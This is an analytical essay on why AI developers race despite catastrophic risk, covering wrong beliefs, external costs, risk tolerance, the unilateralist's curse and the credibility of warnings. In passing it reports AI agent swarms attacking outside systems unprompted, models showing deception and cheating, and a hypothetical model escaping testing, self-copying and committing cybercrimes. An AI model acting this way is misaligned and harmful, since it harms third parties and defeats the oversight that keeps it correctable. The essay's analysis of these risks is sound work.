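# Why AI developers race recklessly: wrong beliefs about risk, costs borne by others, and differences in risk tolerance

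## What are the three explanations of reckless AI racing?

An AI race is a contest between developers, the companies and states that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, in which finishing earlier brings an advantage but moving faster reduces safety. The worry is that developers will accept a higher chance of catastrophe than is good for everyone. Catastrophe here means a disaster caused by AI on the scale of a civilisation, up to human extinction. Researchers and critics have offered three main reasons why developers would take that risk. Developers may misjudge how likely a catastrophe is. They may judge it correctly but leave other people to bear much of the harm. Or they may understand both the odds and the full harm and still take a gamble that others would refuse.

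Speed and safety compete for the same staff, money and time. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list what careful development takes: collecting and cleaning data, testing, research into social effects, and a willingness to delay or abandon a system that fails. The company that gets there first can expect the largest reward, through patents, customers who find it costly to switch, and early access to scarce hardware and talent. A company that moves effort from safety to speed improves its own expected place and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to do the same. But the reward for being first is uncertain. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better than pioneers, since they can copy the pioneer's research and enter a market whose rules are clearer. AI development may also be a continuing effort to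 stay ahead, with no final winner, though their analysis still applies if the leader gains at least a moderate advantage and the field is close.

It is debatable whether AI developers face the incentives of a race. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) separates two claims that people tend to conflate: that many groups are building AI very fast, and that going fast is the best move for each of them even on selfish grounds. The paper compares developers to cities that each haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. If it holds soldiers, there is no prize (the gain that goes to the winner at its rivals' expense), and hurrying is a mistake. The distinction matters because people use "we are in a race" to justify both endangering others and giving up on agreement with rivals.

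### Developers that warn and hurry

The heads of the leading companies have publicly acknowledged the danger. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) introduces its mathematical model of the race with this statement. In January 2026 Amodei warned of civilisation-level damage from superhuman AI without smart and speedy intervention (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

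By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) had attacked outside computer systems without being told to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would still fall short of a catastrophe in the sense above, but he expected the scale to grow if capabilities rose without guardrails. Altman said he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

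Amodei (2026), in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls halting or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He grants that a leading company has more influence over others' safety practices but "also accelerates the field", and he says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical reply, observes that the company calling for a slower pace is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market.

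Three different explanations fit this behaviour. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and if the evidence supports a much higher figure, he is mistaken. A company that is ahead gains more when it sells shares, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a disaster, which suggests that the company leaves that harm out of its calculations. Someone who fears an authoritarian lead in AI may also knowingly accept a danger that others would not.

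### Wrong beliefs, external costs and risk tolerance

A *wrong belief* is an estimate of the probability of catastrophe that departs from what the available evidence supports. Suppose a driver crosses a bridge at full speed because she thinks the road is merely wet, although her dashboard thermometer shows a temperature below freezing. Her belief about the risk of a skid is wrong even if she crosses safely. AI developers have poorer evidence about risk than she does. Engineers cannot yet explain many of the decisions that large neural networks make, and there are too many possible inputs to test each one. Askell and colleagues therefore warn that an over-confident company may skimp on precautions or release a system that causes unintended harm. Developers can also overestimate the risk, in which case they move more slowly than they should.

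An *external cost* is a cost of a developer's choice that falls on others and that the developer does not count. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A buyer who fears bad brakes can shop elsewhere, but a pedestrian in front of the car is not a customer and cannot put that pressure on the maker. Similarly, software that scores defendants before trial can wrong people who had no part in buying it, and future generations cannot sue or boycott today's AI developers.

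A cost is external only if it falls on others and the developer leaves it out of its decisions. A developer that cared about strangers as much as itself could still harm them, but it would have counted that harm in its decisions, so there would be no external cost. Some external costs fall on rivals, and the part that falls on people outside the race is the *bystander cost*. A large enough disaster can also harm the developer. A danger that harms every rival, whichever of them causes it, is a *shared hazard*. Askell and colleagues note that companies will not treat such a harm as external if it affects them or their customers, though they may still give it too little weight.

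*Risk tolerance* is how large a chance of disaster someone accepts for a given gain. Two climbers who agree on the odds of an avalanche and have similar families waiting at home can still differ in risk tolerance, so that one sets out and the other stays in the hut. A *value difference* is a related disagreement about how good or bad an outcome is, rather than how likely it is. Someone who thinks authoritarian control of AI would be nearly as bad as extinction will take risks to prevent it that seem mad to someone who thinks it would be merely unfortunate.

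In their 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They call this a worst case, reasoning that other motives will rarely push against responsible development. But Amodei's stated reason for staying in the race, fear of who else might win, is not a profit motive, and it pushes towards speed. Sincere concern for the public good can therefore make a developer hurry more than a company that only wants money.

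Racing is not proof of high risk tolerance either. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a study of why groups fail to coordinate, argues that actors who dislike risk may race harder. They see the loss of sovereignty or market position as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as only a possible later event, so keeping up looks like the cautious choice. This reasoning depends on the claim that losing the race is a certain disaster, which a developer may believe too readily.

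### Too much risk by what measure?

Economists usually judge whether a developer is reckless by comparing its choice with that of a social planner, a hypothetical decision-maker who is well informed and counts everyone's losses. By this standard, a developer takes too much risk when it takes more than the planner would.

People disagree about whose welfare should count. The planner in Tan's model counts only the two rivals' welfare, so a catastrophe that harms each rival by an amount D harms society by 2D. Even by that narrow count, competing developers release their systems too early. The gap between the developers' choices and what is best for society widens if we also count the billions of people outside the race. It widens further if we include people not yet born, by an amount that depends on how much one thinks the living owe them.

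Askell and colleagues propose a different standard that doesn't involve a planner. They consider a company to have developed a system responsibly if the risks are at "levels most people would consider tolerable", given their severity, and if most people would also accept the amount of evidence behind the risk estimates. They think this will generally keep the risk of irreversible catastrophe very low. The two standards can lead to different conclusions. A planner who expected AI to cure most major diseases within a decade might accept a chance of disaster that most people would reject. A developer with a low risk estimate but hardly any evidence for it would fail Askell and colleagues' standard.

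Counting everyone's losses does not always favour delay. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The planner should also count deaths like this, so someone who expects very large medical gains will think a higher level of risk is best.

Differences in risk tolerance are the hardest of the three causes to resolve. Two planners who know all the facts and weigh everyone's losses impartially could still disagree about how much chance of disaster to accept for a given gain, and no further evidence would show either to be wrong. An over-confident developer is mistaken by its own standards, since it would choose differently if it read the evidence properly. A developer that leaves others to bear much of the harm is serving its own interests at their expense. A developer that is merely bolder than most has made no demonstrable error, so the complaint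 against it has to be that it imposes its own taste for risk on people who never agreed to it.

### External costs or a "knowledge problem"?

An exchange from 2024 shows why it is useful to distinguish ignorance from external cost. In *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for donors from the charity Founders Pledge, Barnes (2024) argued that big technology companies have an incentive to act irresponsibly because they stand to earn enormous profits while society bears the harm, as it does when chemical firms pollute rivers, and that competition pushes even well-meaning companies to cut corners.

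Matthew Barnett objected in a comment under Barnes's post that an AI that threatens human existence also threatens its developers, so it is unclear whether fully rational and informed developers would have any incentive to race dangerously. He granted that AI imposes costs on outsiders, but said every technology does. He thinks the main danger is a "knowledge problem," in which developers may act unwisely because the long-term effects of widespread AI use are hard to predict. Barnett insisted on the distinction because he would address large external costs, if external benefits do not outweigh them, with something like a tax on AI development or regulation with a similar effect, whereas he would address ignorance with research into how AI is likely to unfold.

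Barnett is right that a company whose own staff would die in the disaster would bear some of the harm, unlike a chemical works that poisons people downstream. But a developer that considers only itself weighs its small share of a worldwide loss against gains that may be very large for it. Barnett's conclusion therefore needs a further premise, either that developers care about other people roughly as much as themselves, or that the benefits of AI spill over to outsiders as widely as the harms do, so that developers under-count both. It also requires that developers have no rivals, since competition can hurry even developers who know the danger and would suffer from it themselves.

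His "knowledge problem" also covers more than wrong beliefs. Suppose the best available evidence supports a 10% chance of catastrophe and a developer believes exactly that. Neither the developer nor the planner knows whether catastrophe will happen, and if it does, the cause is bad luck on a risk that both had put at 10%. Research would help them both. A developer that believes 2% on the same evidence has a different problem, which may persist however much research others publish if the developer ignores it.

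### One developer and three fractions

In a simple model of how the causes combine, a single developer with no competitors chooses how much extra risk of catastrophe, x, to accept in return for faster progress. More risk brings more benefit, but each further increment adds less. At risk level x, a little more risk adds A/x in benefit per unit of risk, where A sets the scale of the benefits, so every doubling of the risk adds the same amount. The expected loss is L·x, where L is the loss that a catastrophe would inflict on everyone.

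A planner accepts more risk until the marginal benefit, A/x, equals the marginal cost, L. The best level of risk is therefore x = A/L, which is 1% if A is one hundredth of L.

The developer makes the same comparison with a smaller cost. Let m be its belief about the risk as a fraction of what the evidence supports, so that m = 1/2 if it believes 5% where the evidence says 10%. Let s be the share of the loss that it bears or otherwise counts as its own. Let w be the weight it gives to a loss it does recognise, compared with the planner's weight, so that a smaller w means greater risk tolerance. The developer counts only m·s·w of the true cost and stops where A/x = m·s·w·L, which gives

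x = (A/L) / (m·s·w).

Suppose a developer thinks the risk is half what it really is (m = 1/2), counts a quarter of the damage (s = 1/4) and is twice as willing as the planner to bear it (w = 1/2). The product is 1/16, so the developer accepts a risk of 16% when the best level is 1%. These fractions are made up to keep the arithmetic simple, but none is extreme on its own.

The developer does not see its 16% risk as reckless. It believes the risk is 8% and counts only a quarter of the loss L as its own, so it calculates an expected loss of 2% of L. It then gives that loss half weight, which leaves 1% of L. A planner who accepts a 1% risk also faces an expected loss of 1% of L, so by its own accounting the developer is as careful as the planner.

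Correcting only one cause lowers the risk from 16% but still leaves it at least four times too high. The risk falls to 8% if the developer has accurate beliefs, to 4% if it counts the whole loss, and to 8% if it adopts the planner's caution.

The three fractions multiply, so how much of the 15-percentage-point excess risk each correction removes depends on the order of the corrections. There are six possible orders.

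| Order of correction | Risk after each step (%) | Points removed by belief | Points removed by cost share | Points removed by tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, cost share, tolerance | 16 → 8 → 2 → 1 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Belief, tolerance, cost share | 16 → 8 → 4 → 1 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Cost share, belief, tolerance | 16 → 4 → 2 → 1 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Cost share, tolerance, belief | 16 → 4 → 2 → 1 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
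| Tolerance, belief, cost share | 16 → 8 → 4 → 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Tolerance, cost share, belief | 16 → 8 → 2 → 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

The developer's wrong beliefs account for 8 of the 15 points of excess risk if they are corrected first, but only 1 if they are corrected last. So whether "most of the excess risk comes from over-confidence" is true depends on what is assumed about the other two causes. Averaging over all six orders gives belief 4 points, cost share 7 and tolerance 4, which is a fair way to divide the blame but does not predict what any reform would achieve. The ratios are the same in any order. The wrong belief doubles the risk, the uncounted cost quadruples it and the extra tolerance doubles it.

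Each added percentage point of risk also does more net harm when the risk is already high. After subtracting the added benefits, running a 16% risk instead of 1% does harm equivalent to about 12% of L. At 8% the harm is about 5% of L, at 4% it is 1.6%, and at 2% it is 0.3%. Halving the risk from 16% to 8% therefore prevents harm of about 7% of L, while the last halving prevents very little, whichever cause is corrected.

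### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the developer enjoys all the benefits, so that only the losses spill over to others. Suppose instead that it captures a fraction b of the benefits, and the rest goes to patients, customers and the public. Its choice becomes x = (A/L)·b/(m·s·w). If b is 1/4, like s, the two cancel and the risk falls to 4%, even though the developer still bears only a quarter of the losses. This is the arithmetic behind Barnett's proviso about external benefits, and it shows that an external cost by itself does not establish that a developer is moving too fast. The developer could also be wrong about A, the gains from speed, which is Grace's worry about imaginary prizes. If it thinks these gains are twice what they are, it will accept twice the risk, however well it understands the danger.

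The particular numbers depend on the assumption that each doubling of risk brings the same benefit. If the marginal benefit instead fell with the square of x, the causes would still multiply, but the same three fractions would raise the risk fourfold instead of sixteenfold. The formula fails once m·s·w drops below one hundredth, because it then gives a risk above 100%. A literal head count would put a company far below that, since a staff of 5,000 is less than a millionth of humanity. The formula also treats the three fractions as independent, but a small s can lower m, because a developer that bears little of the loss has less reason to look hard for evidence of it.

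Above all, the developer in the earlier formula has no rivals, so being careful only means giving up some benefit. In a race, a careful developer may lose the prize and still suffer the catastrophe if a rival goes ahead. Tan shows that when a disaster would hit the leader and the follower alike, the harm cancels out of each developer's comparison between going first and coming second. Developers who know the odds and fully count their own loss may then still deploy too early, which cannot happen in the formula when m, s and w all equal 1.

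Developers with rivals also act on beliefs that a lone developer would have no reason to hold. An essay in TIME describes people on thin ice who could all get where they are going if they stepped carefully. One of them reasons that sprinting might make everyone fall through, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob. Even if he has estimated the strength of the ice perfectly, he runs because of a belief about Bob, which the formula doesn't include.

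The three explanations also leave out whether a developer is ahead or behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game in which people choose between safe development and unsafe development, which is faster but adds to their own risk. The researchers varied the maximum risk across three versions of the game to test whether players respond to the level of danger, their own taste for risk or the state of the contest. As the title says, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. Each player's risk in the game is private, whereas an AI catastrophe would be shared, so the result does not carry over directly. But it suggests that the same person, with fixed beliefs and a fixed attitude to risk, may play safe when ahead and take chances when behind.

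## How do wrong beliefs about catastrophe speed up a race, and can shared evidence correct them?

A developer that underestimates the danger of its own work moves faster, which also puts pressure on rivals that have read the evidence correctly. Whether sharing evidence helps depends on why the developers' estimates differ, because a low estimate is not always a mistake.

### Ignorance, disagreement and error

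A sensible captain can hit a rock in a channel nobody has charted, and that does not show she judged badly. If the only chart is old and faded, two experienced pilots may study it and reach different conclusions. Of these sailors, only a captain who sails on a hunch while a good chart lies unopened in a drawer holds a wrong belief, which the available evidence would correct.

People who argue about AI risk often fail to distinguish between missing evidence, evidence that a developer has but hasn't examined, and disagreement between developers, as Barnett did with his "knowledge problem". Research would supply missing evidence, but it would not make a developer examine the evidence she already has. Developers who disagree need either evidence on the exact point in dispute or a rule for deciding while they still disagree.

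Outsiders can't easily tell whether a disagreement is reasonable. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people must reach the same estimate if they start from the same assumptions and their estimates and rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) notes that the assumption of identical starting points is especially doubtful in practice. So if two developers discuss the chance of catastrophe and still disagree, they may have started with different assumptions about how technology behaves, or one of them may be reasoning badly or withholding information.

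### How people come to underestimate a danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die, including the people who built it. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why they think clever people are trying to build it anyway. They think ordinary human failings explain more than cynical calculation does, though they accept that calculation plays a part. An engineer who expects disaster may reason that another company will cause it if his own does not, and that meanwhile he can enjoy a very large salary and a chance of being on the winning side. They quote Elon Musk, who said in June 2025 that AI was happening with or without him and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator.

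Optimism is one of these failings, and people who overrate their chances are more likely to start a company. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI executives to a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses letters from engineers about specific faults in his plans, and puts the chance of trouble at 20%. They think he reached that number by admitting only as much risk as he couldn't deny, without measuring anything.

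People also get used to large risks. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Many AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%, more than ten thousand times that limit, and carry on working. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a parallel with anaesthetists, who by the 1950s were losing between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000. The rate stayed there for more than two decades, then fell about a hundredfold once the profession adopted a simple set of monitoring standards in the 1980s. Hyman and Silver, whom they quote, argue that anaesthetists had the information all along, but compared their record with the rest of medicine, thought it good, and came to see each death as unavoidable.

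The anaesthetists knew the death rate but were wrong about how low it could go. An AI researcher who gives a 15% chance of catastrophe and keeps working may likewise have an accurate estimate that no longer alarms him. Familiarity with danger therefore produces risk tolerance at least as much as it produces wrong beliefs, and better evidence about the probability would not remove that tolerance.

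Motivated reasoning, the habit of holding unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence, distorts estimates. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a smoker, whose work others cited before Congress in the 1960s to cast doubt on the link between cigarettes and lung cancer. AI executives stand to gain far more from believing their work is safe than a smoker does from believing smoking is safe. But people who have built careers on warning about AI also have reasons to discount its benefits, so motives alone do not show which side is biased.

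Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many executives accept the argument that AI is dangerous without really expecting the danger to happen. They cite a man who later started a leading AI company and who had remarked that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They doubt that anyone who pictured his own friends and family dying could say this so lightly.

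### Does self-deception explain the race?

This account is hard to refute with executives' statements, because Yudkowsky and Soares can read a low risk estimate as optimism and a high one as still too low or not sincerely felt. Testing it requires predictions that could turn out false.

If self-interest distorts judgement, people with a commercial stake in AI should think the danger smaller than equally expert people without one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) roughly tests this with a survey. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI research, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.57 among people in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers. The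 difference between industry and academia is in the direction we would expect from self-interest, but it is small, and fewer than twenty of the respondents worked in industry. People in industry were also the least inclined to agree that safety work slows progress and wastes time. We can infer little from this survey about founders, who have far more at stake than their engineers.

The much larger gap between safety researchers and everyone else could come from differences in knowledge. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas, so they may be unconcerned because they haven't looked at the arguments. But worry may also lead people to read about safety, and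 Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship for people already interested in the subject. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons to doubt engineers who justify their work by saying that China will build dangerous AI first if they don't. They point out that nobody gave this justification when OpenAI began in 2015, and they argue that anyone who sincerely feared dangerous AI from either side would at least raise the idea of a treaty. The first point is weaker than it looks, because Chinese companies were much less of a threat in 2015 and the justification could have become true since. The second is weaker than when they wrote, because Amodei and Altman have both now called for a slower pace, though neither has stopped building.

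Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest argument is about selection. They say that some people in 2015 thought making superhuman AI safe would be as hard as launching rockets, but none of those people founded OpenAI. The people who did start AI companies had somehow persuaded themselves that things would be fine. Selection would put optimists in charge even if nobody deceived themselves, because the people who honestly underestimate the risk are the ones who go ahead.

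### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and his co-authors named this effect. They imagine several agents, each able to carry out a project alone and wanting to do so only if it would benefit everyone. None of them knows the project's true value, so each makes an estimate with a random error. A harmful project goes ahead if just one agent overestimates its value by enough. This becomes more likely as the number of agents grows, even though none of them is greedy and their errors are not biased towards optimism, because the highest estimate determines whether the project goes ahead, even if the average is close to the truth.

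If each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good, and their errors are independent, the probability P that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous AI system to be safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 67%. With one developer that chance is 20%, and with ten it is about 89%.

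Real developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because they hire from the same small pool of people, read the same papers and may rely on the same safety tests. If their errors coincide completely, the chance that somebody proceeds is 20% however many developers there are. In an intermediate case, their errors coincide half the time and are independent the rest of the time. The table shows the risk in each case if any developer may proceed alone, and if they proceed only after a majority vote.

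| Errors of five developers | At least one wrongly proceeds | Majority wrongly votes to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 6% |
| Shared half the time | 44% | 13% |
| Always shared | 20% | 20% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also make voting less effective. A vote nearly removes the danger when the developers judge independently and does nothing when they all make the same mistake. The 20% in the bottom row is not reassuring either, because when a shared error occurs, all five developers proceed at once and none is left to give a warning. Checks by people with different training and tests are most useful when errors are shared.

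Unlike an AI race, the model used by Bostrom and his co-authors gives the project the same value whoever undertakes it. In a race, a developer that correctly sees the danger may still follow an optimistic rival, like the person on thin ice who runs because Bob might, so a single mistake can draw several developers into the race. The curse also applies to attempts to stop. If a voluntary pause needs all five developers and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking it unnecessary, the pause has a 67% chance of failing.

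Bostrom and his co-authors propose several ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. Agents can pool their data and reasoning, though people often still disagree when fully informed. Each agent can also correct for the curse privately, by supposing that its own estimate is the highest and working out the action's expected value on that assumption. In a version of the model where both the true values and the errors typically differ from zero by about one unit, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. An AI developer with three serious rivals should thus require much stronger evidence of safety than a monopolist would.

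When beliefs will not converge, one suggestion is that agents follow a group decision even if they still disagree with it. American biologists did something similar in 1974. They did not yet agree on how dangerous research on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) was, but they agreed to stop it until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

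A vote among AI developers could leave out many sceptics, because people who judged a project harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about who founded AI companies, a vote among those companies would leave them out. Bostrom and his co-authors anticipate this problem and also consider extending the vote to everyone the project would affect.

Critics reply that acting alone has often done good, and Bostrom and his co-authors concede this. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret records showing how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that successes may simply be more memorable than failures, and that the curse may have helped in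 the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. A further answer in the case of AI is that society can benefit from mavericks when it can undo their mistakes, but it could not undo an extinction.

### What do experts disagree about?

If experts' estimates differed mainly because some had missed established facts, sharing those facts would narrow the gap. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. For existential risk, they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They then compared arguments from opposite sides to look for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

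| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of claims in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and mechanisms | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Both sides spend much of their debate on current facts, but those facts account for much less of their disagreement. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Yampolskiy thinks that AI systems will modify themselves beyond anyone's control and that humanity would get no second chance. Their disagreement comes more from unclear evidence than from either man refusing to look at clear evidence.

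The study's speakers were guests of one podcast, who do not represent the field and whose public statements may not reflect their private motives. The models also had to fill in many premises that speakers left unstated, including over 40% of the premises about values, so the low figure for values depends partly on how well they did this. Two people reviewed 200 extracted arguments, and for 196 of them neither had reservations. But a disagreement about mechanisms can still come from motivated reasoning, if each side accepts the mechanism that suits it.

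### Can argument and evidence change estimates?

Even long and careful discussion may change little. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with very different estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The eleven sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and the eleven concerned participants were experts on the subject. They read, debated and made forecasts over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31.

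The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The debate may have caused little of even this small movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

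The participants also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly one percentage point out of more than twenty. In their example of a fairly informative question, a sceptic who starts at 1% would fall to about 0.4% if the event did not happen and rise to about 3.4% if it did, which is still far from someone at 20%.

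Part of the reason is that the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of how the arrival of humans had wiped out many large animals. The gap narrowed when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, including large falls in population or wellbeing. The sceptics' median estimate was then 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement was about how soon disaster might come, which matters a great deal to a developer deciding what to do this year.

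Scientists who undertake similar exercises report somewhat more change in beliefs. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had worked with an intellectual opponent said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said the answer was complicated. These scientists could usually test the disputed question with an experiment, which is impossible for extinction.

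The results suggest that demonstrations persuade sceptics better than theory does. Sceptics in the forecasting study gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. Evidence of that general kind has since begun to appear. Yoshua Bengio, who led the 2026 International AI Safety Report, told Transformer in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the past year, when some leading models showed early signs of deception and cheating. The forecasting study predates these findings, so we can't tell from it how far they would change its sceptics' views.

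### When the warning comes from a rival

A developer has to consider a warning's source as well as its content. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab may gain ground if its warning leads the other to slow down. The other lab knows this, so it suspects that the warning exaggerates the danger.

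An invented example shows how much such suspicion can matter. A lab thinks there is a 10% chance that the next generation of AI is dangerous. Its rival's warning system sounds 90% of the time when there is danger and 5% of the time when there is none. If the lab trusts its rival completely, a warning raises its estimate to 67%. Suppose instead the lab thinks there is an even chance that the rival would announce a danger whatever its system showed, to slow everyone else down. The same warning then raises its estimate only to 17%. If both labs had agreed to stop at 50%, they will carry on, even though the rival may be reporting honestly.

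Independent checks can make the warning persuasive again. If the lab could run its own tests that exposed 90% of false warnings and confirmed every true one, a warning that passed them would raise the lab's estimate to 67% again. The tests would have to expose about 80% of false warnings for the estimate to reach even 50%. This fits the paper's conclusion that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves.

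The paper also finds that selecting evidence to make a warning more alarming can undermine trust in shared evidence. If a lab publishes only its most frightening results, its rivals have a reason to discount all of them. Publishing every result, including the reassuring ones, under a procedure fixed in advance makes the lab's warnings easier to believe. Karpf's complaint that Anthropic called for a slower pace while leading the race and preparing to sell shares is an example of the suspicion the paper models.

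Even credible warnings may not stop the race. In what the paper calls a "hysteresis trap", each lab fears losing its place, so it waits for too high a level of risk before it acts. (Hysteresis is a term from physics for a system that stays in an old state after the conditions that produced it have changed.) Both labs can then learn more about the risk from compelling evidence and keep racing anyway. Checks by rivals solve the problem of trust, but a lab still loses just as much by falling behind.

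Rivals would find a warning harder to dismiss as one company's ploy if it drew on evidence from several developers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early-warning system modelled on bank regulation. One alarm would go off when several labs crossed a previously announced danger threshold within the same period, and another when the same method of defeating safeguards worked on systems from two or more labs. A foreign government might still suspect that a whole national industry was exaggerating the danger.

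### Evidence that makes a race worse

Some shared information can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can gain speed by neglecting safety. They were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities can increase the danger, since a team that knows the contest is close has more reason to cut corners. This complicates warnings, because a lab that shows rivals a dangerous new ability in its system also shows them how far ahead it is.

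Tan argues that a limited accident would barely slow the race, although many people hope such a "warning shot" would frighten developers into cooperating. On Tan's account, everyone would raise their estimate of the harm, but the winner would still take nearly everything. The accident could even speed up the race if developers think their own systems are safer than their rivals'. Suppose a developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if it wins and 10% if its rival wins. It then believes that winning would cut the risk by 5 percentage points, and the worse it expects a catastrophe to be, the more that cut is worth to it.

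Two rivals cannot both be the safer one, so if each believes that it is, at least one of them is wrong. Evidence could correct this mistake. Outside testers could compare the developers' safety measures directly, which would be easier than estimating the chance of extinction. A developer that learned it was no safer than its rivals would lose a reason to hurry, though it might still race for the prize.

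Yudkowsky and Soares are also doubtful about warning shots. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that people would probably use a disaster to stop the race only if they had already begun to worry about superhuman AI, so preparation has to come first.

Some beliefs that drive a race concern what rivals will do, rather than how dangerous AI is. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America could not pause because China would not, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Because this argument rests on a prediction about China, stronger proof that AI is dangerous does not answer it. Evidence that China would stop if America did would address it more directly.

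### Has evidence ever changed a developer's mind?

No AI developer appears to have published an estimate of the chance of catastrophe and later cited specific evidence for revising it. Amodei comes close, since he pointed to recent events when he called for a slower pace, but he could have done that without changing his estimate of the ultimate risk. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents misbehaved. The pause shows that evidence can change what a company does, but it doesn't reveal what the company believes about catastrophe.

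The race to build the atomic bomb offers a clearer case. Bostrom and his co-authors recount that the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by confiding in colleagues he set Britain's bomb project in motion. He later joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. He left after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, but the project continued.

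## Who bears the cost of an AI catastrophe, and can liability make developers count it?

A developer that reads the evidence correctly may still take too much risk, because most of the people a disaster would harm have no say in the developer's decisions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of an AI model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The developer has not yet sold the model, so no customer could have demanded a safer version.

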